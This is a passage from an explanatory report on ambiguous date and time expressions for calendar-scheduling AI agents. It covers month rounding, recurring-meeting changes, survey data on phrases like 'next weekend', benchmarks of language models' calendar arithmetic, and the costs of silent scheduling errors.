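- Rounding up gives the first day of the next month, 1 March.
- Strict rounding gives an error.

They call a date expression ambiguous if and only if strict rounding gives an error, which happens exactly when rounding up and rounding down give different dates. Adding days never causes this problem, so "in 90 days" has one answer, while "in three months" may have two.

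Common software resolves ambiguous dates in different ways. Adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2006 in Java's date library, but 1 March 2006 in the date command from Coreutils, a standard set of Linux tools. Monat and colleagues connect this to a US tax rule that lets a widowed person exclude up to $500,000 of the gain on a home, instead of $250,000, if the sale is no later than two years after the spouse's death. If the spouse died on 29 February 2004 and the sale was on 1 March 2006, a program using Coreutils would allow the higher limit, but one using Java would not.

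Coreutils counts the extra days into the next month instead of simply rounding up, so 31 January 2023 plus one month is 3 March. One month from 1 February is 1 March, so starting a day later gives an earlier result. In Google Sheets, one function gives 28 February 2022 as the date 18 years after 29 February 2004, but another counts only 17 full years between those two dates.

Adding months one at a time can also give a different date from adding them all at once. Monat and colleagues note that 31 March plus two months is 31 May, but adding one month twice gives 30 May if the program rounds down and 1 June if it rounds up. An agent could easily make this mistake when it creates a series of separate reminders. If it calculates each date from the one before, rounding down, a series that starts on 31 January 2027 moves to 28 February and then stays on the 28th of each month. If it counts from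 31 January every time, it gets 28 February, 31 March and 30 April.

For legal deadlines, the law may specify how to count months. Monat and colleagues cite a French rule of civil procedure that rounds down, and a European regulation that they say counts a month as 30 days. An agent should therefore look for the relevant rule before it asks the user, who may not know it.

Often the rounding makes no difference. Suppose the agent only needs to know whether a date plus one month falls on or before 15 March. Rounding down gives the last day of one month and rounding up gives the first day of the next, so the answer is the same either way. Monat and colleagues call an expression rounding-insensitive if it has the same value in both modes. In these cases the agent doesn't need to ask the user about the rounding, even though the date itself may be ambiguous.

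They built an analysis that looks for expressions where rounding does matter. It works through a program under both modes, tracking the possible year, month and day of each date, and reports conditions under which the results might differ. They applied it to a program that calculates French housing benefits, written in Catala, a programming language for turning legislation into code. The program is about 20,000 lines long, including the text of the law.

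One calculation found to be ambiguous adds two years to a date of birth and takes the first day of the resulting month as a limit. For someone born on 29 February, adding two years gives 28 February or 1 March, depending on the rounding, so the limit is 1 February or 1 March. A one-day difference in rounding therefore moves the limit by a month, and the result is in doubt for any day in that February.

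The automatic analysis found two such problems. The researchers found another 16 after extracting some durations by hand, because the tool couldn't yet follow them from one part of the program to another. Ten of the problems could arise only for dates before 2023. The method can raise false alarms, but the researchers found none in this program.

Catala now stops with an error when a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has chosen a direction. For the age checks in the housing program, the researchers chose to round up for the time being and tried to contact the responsible agencies. They also suggest calculating the result both ways and using whichever favors the claimant. Similarly, if a user wants a reminder to cancel a subscription within three months, a calendar agent can choose 28 February over 1 March without asking, because the earlier date is safe under both readings and the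 later one may be too late.

### Moving a meeting that repeats

A series can become ambiguous again when the user changes it. "Move my Monday meeting to Tuesday", said on 8 December, could apply only to the meeting on the 14th, to that meeting and all later ones, or to the whole series, including past meetings. The last reading is unlikely because it would change the record of when earlier meetings took place.

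People who change a repeating event by hand in Google Calendar must then choose which events in the series the change applies to. Stony Brook University's *Setting Up a Recurring (Repeating) Meeting in Google Calendar* tells staff to pick "Only this event" when they want to move one Friday meeting to a Thursday. An agent that uses a calendar tool has to make that choice itself, because it must specify which event or series to change.

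iCalendar can record either kind of change. To change a single meeting, a program identifies it by its original start time, which stays the same even after the meeting moves. It can also mark the change as applying to "this and future" meetings, in which case every later one moves by the same amount. Desruisseaux notes two limits. Later meetings that already have their own separate changes stay where they are, so the agent should check for them and tell the user. And if the series takes place on Mondays and Wednesdays, this method can't move the Mondays alone. The program has to end the old series and create two new ones.

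The user's reason often shows how many meetings to move. "I'm at the dentist on Monday" suggests moving one meeting, while "Mondays aren't working for me" suggests moving all the later ones too. Without such a clue, the agent can still move the 14 December meeting to the 15th, because that move is correct under every reading. It can then ask, "Just this week, or every week from now on?"

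## What do people mean by "next weekend" and similar phrases?

Many instructions give a date relative to an anchor date, usually today. Everyone agrees that "tomorrow" is one day after the anchor date, but people disagree about "next weekend". If a user says on Tuesday 8 December, "Block out next weekend for the house move", some people would expect the agent to block 12 and 13 December, and others 19 and 20 December. Both uses are normal English, so no calendar rule can settle which is correct, but surveys can show how common each one is.

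### How Britons label the coming weekends

On Monday 13 and Tuesday 14 September 2021, the polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose the best label for each of several weekends, with options ranging from "last weekend" to "the weekend after the weekend after next". According to YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'*, 56% called the coming weekend, 18 and 19 September, "next weekend", and 40% called it "this weekend". For the weekend after that, 23% chose "next weekend" and 67% chose "the weekend after next".

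The answers depended heavily on age. Among people aged 18 to 29, 59% called the coming weekend "this weekend" and 30% called it "next weekend". People in their thirties also favored "this weekend", by 51% to 41%, and people in their forties were almost evenly split. About 70% of people aged 50 and over said "next weekend".

Forty percent of respondents called the coming weekend "this weekend", but only 23% called the following one "next weekend". Some people must have used "next weekend" for neither, and called the second one "the weekend after next".

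### From a label to a probability

YouGov gave people a date and asked for the phrase. An agent has the phrase and needs the date. Bayes' rule connects the two: the probability of a date, given the phrase, is proportional to how often people use the phrase for that date, multiplied by how likely the date was before the user said anything. If both weekends were equally likely beforehand, that second factor cancels out:

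P(coming weekend, given "next weekend") = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.23) ≈ 0.71

For a user aged 18 to 29, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.49), or about 0.38, that they mean the earlier weekend, so the best guess switches to the later one. For people in their thirties and those over 50, the published figures give only an upper limit on how many call the later weekend "next weekend", so we can calculate only a lower limit for this probability.

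| Age of user | Call the coming weekend "next" | Call the one after it "next" | Probability that "next weekend" is the coming one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 56% | 23% | 71% |
| 18 to 29 | 30% | 49% | 38% |
| 30 to 39 | 41% | At most 43% | At least 49% |
| 50 and over | About 70% | At most 21% | At least 77% |

"The weekend after next" is also ambiguous. 67% of people used it for 25 and 26 September and 18% for 2 and 3 October, which gives a 79% chance that it means the earlier of those weekends. Among young people the figures were 39% and 36%, so an agent can infer almost nothing from the phrase about which of the two they mean.

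These probabilities hold only if the two weekends were equally likely to begin with, and an agent with access to the calendar often has evidence that they were not. Suppose the user will be abroad for all of the coming weekend, so the agent gives it only a 10% chance of being the weekend of the house move. Bayes' rule then gives 0.10 × 0.56 / (0.10 × 0.56 + 0.90 × 0.23), or about 21%. With the figures for all adults, the coming weekend is the better guess as long as its starting probability is above about 29%.

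The survey also covers only one country and two days early in the week. On a Friday, hardly anyone would call the next day "next weekend". Antidote's *There's Always Next Week* (2020), a blog post from a maker of writing software, similarly says that "next Saturday", said on a Friday or Saturday, should mean the Saturday of the following week, because people would call the nearer one "tomorrow" or "today". But according to Antidote, many native speakers also take "next Saturday" to mean the second Saturday from now when they hear it on a Tuesday. The evidence for this is only an informal online survey and a student paper. Still, it is a reason not to apply the 71% to "next Friday" in the request for a London call, since people may treat weekdays and weekends differently.

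A user's own habits are probably better evidence than any survey. If they wrote "dinner with Sam next weekend" on a Monday last month and had the dinner that Saturday, the agent has some evidence that they use the phrase to mean the coming weekend. Without such evidence, whether 71% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### "Moved forward two days"

Psychologists have studied another scheduling phrase for almost thirty years. They tell people, "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days", and ask what day it is on now. Some answer Monday and others Friday. The usual explanation is that people who say Friday imagine themselves travelling towards the future, so "forward" means later, while people who say Monday imagine events coming towards them, so "forward" means closer.

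In the original experiment, McGlone and Harding (1998) first had people read sentences such as "we passed the deadline" or "the deadline passed". Those who read about people moving through time said Friday more often, and those who read about events moving said Monday more often.

Feist and Duffy (2015), in *Moving beyond 'Next Wednesday'*, tested whether the wording causes the confusion. They asked 360 administrators at two universities in Newcastle one question each, using one of nine verbs with either "forward" or "backward", so 20 people answered each of the 18 versions. Both the verb and the adverb changed the answers, but the adverb's effect depended on the verb. "Bring" produced more Monday answers with "forward" than with "backward", while "take" did the opposite. For "move", 63% said Monday, averaged over the two adverbs. An agent therefore can't assume that "forward" always means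 earlier or always means later.

Answers also depended on who had moved the meeting. In a second experiment with 108 students, 75% said Monday when a colleague ("she") had moved it, 56% when "I" had, and 44% when "you" had. With 36 students in each group, only the difference between "she" and "you" was statistically significant.

People's answers may even depend on the day of the week they are asked. Medimorec (2021), in *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, put the question to 208 people in the United States, some on a Monday and the others on a Friday. Of those asked on a Monday, 53% said the meeting was now on Friday, compared with 71% of those asked on a Friday. Medimorec suggests that the current day may have been on people's minds, or that they were in a better mood on Fridays. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and since different people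 answered on each day, the groups may have differed in other ways.

The user's first language may also matter. *To each their own*, a review by Feist and Duffy (2023), reports that over 80% of Swedish speakers choose Friday when asked the question in Swedish, while speakers of Mandarin and Standard German mostly choose Monday when asked in their own languages. In a master's thesis, *Does L1 Influence Time Perception in L2?*, van der Burgt (2025) asked the question in English to people who had learned English as a second language. Dutch speakers answered differently from native English speakers, but Mandarin speakers did not, so an agent can't simply assume that users follow the pattern of their first language when they use English.

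So many things influence people's answers that these experiments don't give an agent a dependable probability. They also measure how people understand the sentence, whereas the agent needs to know what the writer meant. The calendar can sometimes settle the question. If a user says on Tuesday 8 December that tomorrow's meeting "has been moved forward two days", it must now be on Friday, because Monday has passed. If the meeting is the following week, an updated invitation from the organizer may show the new date. If the agent has to ask, it can say "Is it now on Monday or Friday?", which avoids the ambiguous word "forward".

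### Which day to count from

An agent can get "tomorrow" wrong by counting from the wrong date. At 8 p.m. on a Tuesday in New York in December, it is 1 a.m. on Wednesday in UTC, so a program that takes today's date from UTC will put "tomorrow" on Thursday instead of Wednesday. Forwarded messages can cause the same error. If a colleague writes "Lunch the day after tomorrow?" on Monday and the user forwards the message to the agent on Tuesday, the colleague still means Wednesday. And when someone who is still up at 12:30 a.m. on Wednesday asks for a reminder "tomorrow morning", they may well mean Wednesday morning.

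Users can also lose track of what day it is, though this seems rarer than one famous result suggests. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015), in *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, asked 1,115 people online what day of the week it felt like. In an ordinary week, 37.5% named a day other than the actual one, and in a week with a public holiday on the Monday, 52.2% did. But people can feel that it is Monday while knowing that it is Tuesday. When Ellis and colleagues asked 65 students in Glasgow what day it actually was, none named a wrong day, although two couldn't say. The students took about 1.4 seconds to answer on a Wednesday and 0.6 seconds on a Monday or Friday.

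An agent therefore has little reason to doubt an ordinary "tomorrow", but it should look out for contradictions. If a user writes on a Tuesday, "Remind me tomorrow, Thursday", they have either lost track of the day or typed the wrong word, and the agent can't tell which day they want.

### What earlier messages can settle

In the 1990s, several research groups built programs that could follow conversations in which people arranged meetings. The groups found that earlier parts of a conversation often supply details that a later sentence leaves out.

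Wiebe, O'Hara and colleagues wrote rules for working out which dates such phrases refer to, based on recorded conversations in Spanish, in *Online Appendix to An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution*. A word like "tomorrow" counts from the date of the conversation, but other phrases can count from a date that someone has just mentioned. If one person says on Monday 23 September, "Let's meet next Monday", and the other replies, "Tuesday is better for me", the rules take "next Monday" to be the 30th and "Tuesday" to be 1 October. Without the mention of "next Monday", "Tuesday" would probably mean the 24th.

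To find the right date, the program keeps a list of every time mentioned so far, with the latest first. It tries each rule on the new phrase, scores the resulting dates and picks the one with the highest score. The score depends on the type of rule and on how long ago someone mentioned the earlier time. But if someone says "Friday" and then "Thursday", the program chooses the Thursday of the following week, although the speaker may have meant the day before that Friday.

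The most recently mentioned time may also belong to another topic. In one conversation, a mother invites her daughter to an event on Wednesday. The daughter says that she has a new job and works from seven to five, then adds that she has lunch from twelve to one. She is referring to Wednesday's lunch break, but a program has to look back past the job to the invitation to identify the day.

People usually agree about such cases when they can see the whole conversation. Wiebe and colleagues had three people who were new to the project mark the times in four conversations, following written instructions. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.91 for the date a meeting would start but only 0.65 for the part of the day it would end. High agreement doesn't prove that the speakers meant those dates, because everyone was following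 the same instructions. The rules give "next weekend" only one meaning, the coming weekend, which would be wrong for many of the young Britons in YouGov's survey.

Verbmobil, a German project from the same period, translated spoken conversations about appointments. Alexandersson, Reithinger and Maier explain in *Insights into the Dialogue Processing of Verbmobil* that it translated the German word "nächste" as "next" if the date came immediately after the time of speaking, and as "following" otherwise. The system therefore had to keep track of the date under discussion.

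Verbmobil could also ask questions. If it detected an impossible date such as 31 April, it suggested a more plausible one and waited for the speaker to accept or reject it. If the speaker rejected it, Verbmobil asked them to repeat everything they had just said. It also checked words that its speech recognition was likely to confuse, such as the German for "thirteenth" and "thirtieth".

### Eight o'clock, midnight and 04/05

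People who marked up these conversations also had to decide whether a time was a.m. or p.m. O'Hara, Wiebe and Payne, in *Instructions for Temporal Annotation of Scheduling Dialogs*, told them to ask themselves whether they would be surprised to be wrong. A meeting "at two" is in the afternoon, because a meeting at 2 a.m. would be surprising. A meeting "at eight" could be in the morning or the evening, so they were told to leave the choice open unless something earlier in the conversation settled it.

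An example from O'Hara and colleagues contains the Spanish phrase "doce a dos", which could mean from twelve to two o'clock, from the 12th to the 2nd, or the 12th at two. The speaker had just said it was ten past eleven and suggested meeting at twelve, so the first meaning is clearly right.

English speakers also mix up 12 a.m. and 12 p.m. By the usual convention, 12 a.m. is midnight and 12 p.m. is noon. "Lunch at 12 am" obviously means noon, but if a user in New York asks in December for a call with Singapore "at 12 am", the agent can't be as sure. Midnight in New York is 1 p.m. in Singapore, and noon in New York is 1 a.m. in Singapore, so someone has to stay up late either way.

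"Midnight on Friday" can refer to the start or the end of Friday, which are 24 hours apart. Software normally treats midnight as the start of a date, so an event at 12 a.m. on Friday 11 December falls at the end of Thursday night. But someone who says applications close at midnight on Friday usually means the end of the day. If the user wants a reminder an hour before, the agent should look up the deadline. If it can't, 11 p.m. on Thursday is early enough under both readings, though the user may wonder why the reminder came so soon.

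The date 04/05 means 5 April in American order and 4 May in British order. A date is unambiguous if one of the numbers is above 12, as in 04/15, or if the numbers match, as in 05/05. That leaves 132 ambiguous dates a year, more than a third of the total. The agent should consider who wrote the date, since a colleague in London who writes "04/05" probably means 4 May, even if the user is American.

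The date a message was sent and any weekday it mentions may also help. On 8 December, "Book a table for 11/12" almost certainly means 11 December, since 12 November is eleven months away. Including the weekday settles 120 of the 132 ambiguous dates in 2027. For example, "Monday 04/05" has to be 5 April, because 4 May is a Tuesday. But "Thursday 01/07" could still be 7 January or 1 July, as both are Thursdays.

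## How well do language models calculate with clocks and calendars?

An agent can notice that an instruction has two readings only if it can work out both. For the weekly Tuesday call at "10 a.m. for us, 3 p.m. for them", the two times stop matching in March. An agent that always puts New York and London five hours apart will miss this and find only one reading. Conversely, an agent that wrongly puts Toronto an hour behind New York will find two possible times for a call at 3 and needlessly ask the user to choose. Both failures come from a wrong calculation, though they look like poor judgment about when to ask.

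### A benchmark for civil time

The most direct test is CivilTime-Bench, from the paper *When 1+1 ≠ 2*. Programs generated its 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions. Another 500 test questions, called HumanTime-500, are more realistic and cover matters such as scheduling, billing cutoffs and deadlines. GPT-5 Pro wrote these, and three people checked them.

There are eleven types of question. They cover adding minutes to a time, crossing the International Date Line, skipped hours, two kinds of problem with repeated hours, business days, intervals, week numbers, the first day of a week, phrases such as "next Monday", and dates that meet a condition, such as the first weekday after the 15th of next month. A correct answer takes one of five forms:

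| Form of answer | When it is correct |
|---|---|
| One moment, with its UTC offset | The question has a single answer, such as 10 a.m. on 11 December at UTC−5 |
| A date or a numbered week | The question is about a day or a week (1 January 2021 is in week 53 of 2020) |
| A pair of moments | The clock time occurs twice, as 1:30 a.m. did in New York on 1 November 2026 |
| An interval | The question needs a start and an end |
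| "ABSTAIN" | No valid moment exists, as with 2:30 a.m. in New York on 8 March 2026 |

A program extracts each answer, standardizes its format and compares it with the reference answer. The two must match exactly, so an answer that is off by one minute scores zero.

The benchmark also has three measures of abstention. Abstention-required accuracy is the share of questions with no valid answer on which the model abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of all other questions on which it abstains anyway. The third measure combines both kinds of mistake:

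Abstain-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct abstentions, FP the number of needless ones and FN the number of missed ones. Suppose that 10 questions out of 100 have no valid answer, and a model abstains on 8 of those and on 9 of the other 90. Its abstention-required accuracy is 80% and its over-abstention rate is 10%, but its Abstain-F1 is 16/27, or 0.59, because 9 of its 17 abstentions were needless. The researchers define these measures but give no scores for them, so it is unclear how often the models abstained when they should have.

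They do report the share of correct answers. These are the results on the 500 realistic questions:

| Model | Minimal instructions | With rules and answer forms | With eight solved examples as well | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% | 67.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% | 63.6% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0% | 45.0% | 46.4% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 20.8% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
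| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 30.2% | 41.4% | No valid result |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 51.8% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 28.8% | 42.2% | 39.6% |

Two of these figures are misleading. The version of Llama that scored zero had not been trained to follow instructions and mostly repeated the question. GPT-5-nano's lower score with examples counts missing answers as wrong. Only 412 of its 500 answers came back in that run, and about 82% of those were right.

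A correct format didn't guarantee a correct answer. When the researchers explained the rules and answer forms to Phi-4, the share of its synthetic answers in a valid form rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, but the share that was correct fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A calendar tool that checks only the format of a time would have accepted most of the wrong answers.

Further training on the synthetic questions (fine-tuning) helped much less than it first appeared to. The four models with usable results scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on the synthetic test, but the three that also had valid results on the realistic questions scored between 36.6% and 45.2% on those. The same programs generated the synthetic training and test questions, so the models may have learned the templates instead of the calendar rules. Week-number questions require a different form of answer in the two sets, but they make up only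 25 of the 500 realistic questions, so this difference can explain at most five percentage points of the gap. Phi-4, Qwen and Llama all did better with eight examples than after fine-tuning, though in practice an agent would have to recognize the type of problem before it could choose the examples.

None of the seven models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and the best current models would probably score much higher. The researchers also limited most answers to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which left little room to work through a problem.

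The bigger limitation for a calendar agent is that CivilTime-Bench mostly tests calculation on instructions whose meaning is already settled. Questions about a repeated hour can specify the first or second occurrence, but a user who wants an alarm at 1:30 rarely will. The synthetic questions also allow only one date for "next Monday", so a model that offered both possible Mondays would be marked wrong.

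Many of the reference answers for ambiguous times are faulty too. In 964 of the 1,134 synthetic test questions of this type, the reference answer lists the same moment twice. Either the clock time occurred only once, or the answer omits one of its two moments. The scoring program counts the repeated moment once, so it marks a model right for naming that moment and wrong for naming two different ones. Mistral scored 69% on this type when it had the rules, although it got only 16% right over the whole synthetic test. Because of the faulty reference answers, the 69% is little evidence that it can recognize an ambiguous time.

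### Places, weekdays and languages

GeoTemp, an earlier benchmark from *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025), helps explain why models get time zone conversions wrong. It contains more than 320,000 questions about 289 places. The hardest kind gives the date and time in one city and asks what time it will be in another city a certain number of hours later.

Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models tested, was almost perfect at adding hours within one city. It got 56.1% of questions right when it had to convert the current time to another city's time, and 33.4% when it had to convert and add hours. But it gave the correct time zone for 90% of the places when asked only for that. Its score on questions that required both steps rose to 76.3% when the questions included the time zones.

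Holtermann and colleagues examined 200 of its errors on those questions. In 48% of them, the model had used the wrong offset for at least one city. In another 25% it had mishandled daylight saving time, and in 22% it had both offsets right but miscalculated the difference between them. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the errors are another reason for an agent to look up offsets in a database.

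*Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs* (Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, mostly from 2024, in ten languages without letting them write out their working. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97.3% right on date arithmetic, durations and repeating events of medium difficulty. Accuracy on such questions fell steadily as the time spans grew. On questions about weekdays and the start and end of a week, most models did much worse for years after 2050, which suggests they were recalling weekdays rather than calculating them. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 38% of these questions right in English and 98% in Hindi.

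An agent can use the weekday in "Monday 04/05" to tell whether the date is April 5 or May 4, but only if it calculates weekdays correctly. A calendar library can do this for any year, regardless of the user's language.

The way a date is written can also affect the result. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and they may split a date in unhelpful places. Google's Gemma 3, for example, splits the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 20 models on date and time questions in five languages. Such splitting strongly predicted errors in Hausa, which has little training text, but mattered much less in languages with plenty of it. The amount of training text can't explain all the differences, because GPT-4o scored only 54.3% in English, compared with 70.0%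 in German and 51.7% in Hausa.

### Knowing the date and using it

An agent also has to notice that time has passed. If it read the calendar in the morning and the user asks in the afternoon whether 3 o'clock is free, it should check the calendar again. It doesn't need to recheck facts that don't change, such as the user's date of birth.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested how agents decide whether to use a tool again or answer from what they already have. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations, each with three different time gaps before the user's last message. People judged which choice the agent should make, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

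The researchers scored each model by averaging how often it used a tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always uses a tool gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%, and most models used tools more often whether or not people wanted them to. The reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before answering included a timestamp less than 4% of the time. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and further training greatly improved the small open models that the researchers tried it on.

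A year later, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* that most of the models they tested did check the time, but some then failed to act on it. They first gave five models 70 date questions each, such as what the date would be in 30 days or whether an appointment had passed. Four models got 69 or 70 right. These questions are far easier than those in CivilTime-Bench because they involve no time zones or clock changes, but they cover much of what an agent needs for everyday reminders.

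The main experiment used conversations in Chinese that resumed after a gap. In one, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent keeps notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening, without mentioning the date. The agent can call a clock tool. A good answer reflects that 6 May has passed, without assuming that the user went to the check-up. The agent might suggest a restful evening or ask which event the user has in mind.

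The same four models consulted the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the user's message didn't include the date. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, did so in 1 of 42. When models checked the clock after the appointment date had passed, they still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 20 of 24 answers and Qwen3.5 in 19 of 23. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did it in none of its 21 answers, so not all current models have this problem.

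The models usually identified the date as past. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers from the four models whose reasoning they could read, including some to prompts that already gave the date. In 116 cases, the reasoning stated that the appointment was over, but the answer treated it as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, calculated that 6 May was a month ago, but then told the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment and go to bed early.

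Telling the models that an event's date had passed worked better than giving them the current date. In 118 matched pairs of cases, adding the current date to the user's message cut the number of answers that treated a past event as upcoming from 71 to 28. In 123 other pairs, a note saying that the event date had passed cut it from 73 to 0. However, 102 of 189 answers that followed such a note contained wording associated with a completed event, although nothing in the records showed that the user had attended. The word check also counted hedged phrases, so fewer than 102 answers may have assumed that the user attended.

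### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Developers at the scheduling company Cronofy arrived at the same remedy. Shutler (2026), in *Why LLMs get dates and times wrong (and how to fix it)*, describes an agent they built for Slack and Microsoft Teams. The agent had access to the current time, but at 11 a.m. it didn't reliably identify a 9 a.m. meeting as past. The developers used ordinary code to label each event as past, in progress or future, so the model no longer had to compare the times.

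They then caused a new problem by giving the model available slots only as UTC times. When a user chose "Thursday at eleven", the agent sometimes picked the wrong day or a time several hours away. They fixed this by listing each slot twice, once in UTC for the calendar and once in the user's local time, worded much as the user would see it. Shutler gives no error rates, and Cronofy sells scheduling tools, but the account fits what Su and colleagues measured. It also fits a result in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026). GPT-5, the best of 13 models, solved 55.3% of the paper's date puzzles without tools. Web search helped the models, but replacing the clues with explicit dates helped considerably more.

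Usually, the model finds the time phrase and puts it into a form that a program can use, and the program computes the date. For the London call, the model picks out "next Friday", "3" and "London", and the harness supplies the anchor date, Tuesday 8 December 2026. Code then finds the Friday, looks up the time zone offsets for that day and converts the time. CivilTime-Bench also recommends using tested calendar libraries for real work and recording the version of the time zone database, so that developers can recheck the results when the rules change.

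Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, developed a general version of this approach. Their models turn time phrases into short pieces of Python code, using a library that the researchers wrote for an existing notation called SCATE. Running the code gives an exact start and end. In this notation, the two readings of "next Friday" would look like this:

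```
Next(Interval.of(2026, 12, 8), Repeating(DAY, WEEK, value=4))
After(Interval.of(2026, 12, 8), Repeating(DAY, WEEK, value=4), n=2)
```

Weekday numbers start at 0 for Monday, so 4 is Friday. The first line finds the first Friday after 8 December, which is the 11th. The second moves forward two Fridays, to the 18th. The library will calculate either date correctly, but the model has to choose which line to write. When the researchers used a language model to generate training examples, they discarded any code that produced an error. That check can't catch the wrong Friday, because both lines run without error.

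### The choice that code can hide

Code can make an ambiguity harder to see. Lui describes a tool that turns "next Tuesday at 2pm", said on Friday 13 March 2026, into 17 March. Few people would object, because the coming Tuesday is also the Tuesday of the following week. But if the user had said it on Monday 9 March, they could have meant the 10th or the 17th. A tool that returns only one date would have to choose between them, and the agent would receive an exact time with a UTC offset and no sign that another date was possible.

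BoundaryML's *Dates, Times, and LLMs* (2025), a summary of a video from a software company, recommends having the model label each date phrase as absolute, relative or recurring. The labels help developers decide when the agent needs to ask a follow-up question. BoundaryML also includes in every prompt the anchor date, from which relative dates are counted, and says this stops the model from guessing what "next Friday" means. The anchor date stops the model from counting from the wrong day, but the user could still mean either the coming Friday or the one after.

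A better tool would return every plausible reading. Given "next weekend", it would list both weekends and leave the choice to the agent. For the weekly call with London, it would list the weeks when the two versions of the series differ.

Such a tool can list only the readings that its programmers thought of. If they didn't know that "biweekly" can mean twice a week, it will return a single series of dates two weeks apart, and the agent will have to rely on the language model to identify the other meaning.

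## What does a wrong guess cost, and what does a question cost?

An agent that has found both possible Fridays for the London call can still pick the wrong one, which does no harm until somebody misses the call. A question takes a little of the user's time right away, since they have to stop, read it and answer.

### Why a wrong time looks like a right one

People notice many computer mistakes at once. An email to a misspelt address usually bounces, and a calendar can reject 31 April. But the calendar accepts both 11 December and 18 December, so a wrong guess about the date of the London call becomes a silent error.

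Ordinary booking software can make the same kind of silent error. *Calendly Incorrectly Schedules British Columbia Appointments After November 1, 2026* (timstringer, July 2026) describes a fault in Calendly, an online appointment-booking service. The user who reported it had booked a 9 a.m. meeting in British Columbia for 6 November. The booking page showed 9 a.m., but the event was listed in Google Calendar as 10 a.m.

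Calendly was still applying the US rules for Pacific time, under which 9 a.m. in November is 17:00 UTC. Under British Columbia's new rules, 17:00 UTC is 10 a.m. Both times were valid, so neither program reported an error.

The user found the mistake only by testing a booking four months ahead. On 15 July a Calendly employee promised a fix by the end of the week, but on 21 July the fault was still there. Another employee announced a separate "Vancouver" time zone on 30 September. SAP's *Incorrect time zone derived in appointment creation* describes a similar fault in the company's sales software, which gives new appointments a different time zone from the one in the employee's record without displaying an error message.

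To catch such a mistake before the day of the event, someone has to compare the calendar with another record. In *November 1 time change*, Island Health told patients in British Columbia to go by the time their clinic had given them by phone, text, email or letter, and to check that their calendar showed the same time. A user who speaks an instruction to an agent may have only their own memory to check the calendar against.

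### Five factors in the cost of a wrong guess

The cost depends mainly on the size of the shift, the people affected, the time until discovery, reversibility and repetition.

A small error can do as much harm as a large one. If a half-hour call is entered an hour off, the user misses all of it, just as they would if it were a week off. Small errors can also be harder to spot. Somebody will probably notice beforehand if a one-day error moves a Friday meeting to Saturday, but a meeting moved from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. still looks plausible. The direction of the error matters too, because a patient who arrives at the dentist an hour early has to wait, while one who arrives an hour late has probably lost the appointment.

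When an event involves several people, a wrong time does less harm if they all have the same one. If an agent books a team meeting for 3 p.m. when the user meant 2, and all eight colleagues accept the invitation, they will probably turn up together at 3 and lose little. The London call, however, fails because the user expects it on the 11th and the guests expect it on the 18th. Finding another time also takes longer when there are more guests.

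If the user spots the wrong date in the agent's reply, they can correct it with one more sentence. If they notice a week later, the guests may already have turned down other meetings or bought train tickets, and if they notice on the day itself, it may be too late to fix the mistake.

An agent can nearly always change the calendar entry, but it can't undo what people did because of it. A missed flight stays missed.

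A wrong recurrence rule repeats the mistake until someone notices. If eight people lose 15 minutes at each of three weekly meetings, they lose six hours of work in total. The New York and London series is wrong for only a few weeks of the year, which limits the damage but means people take longer to notice the mistake. In *Zoom API recurring meeting bug*, a developer lists two repeating meetings whose times Zoom's software returned six and nine hours late. A program that copied those times into a calendar would have repeated the error on every affected date.

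These factors explain why the same slip can be trivial in one case and ruinous in another:

| | Reminder to water the plants | Hospital appointment | Deadline for a court appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift that does harm | Several days | An hour | A day, or less |
| People affected | The user | The patient, the clinic and anyone who could have used the slot | The client, the lawyer and the other side |
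| Likely discovery | When the user sees the plants | At the reception desk | When the court rejects the papers |
| Remedy | Water them | Another appointment, perhaps weeks later | Often none |
| If it repeats | Unhealthy plants | A broken course of treatment | Usually happens only once |

Courts can be very strict about deadlines. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal, although the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed within the judge's deadline but after the legal one, and the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the appeal was too late. Courts are unlikely to be more lenient with a user whose agent miscounts a deadline than with someone who relied on a judge.

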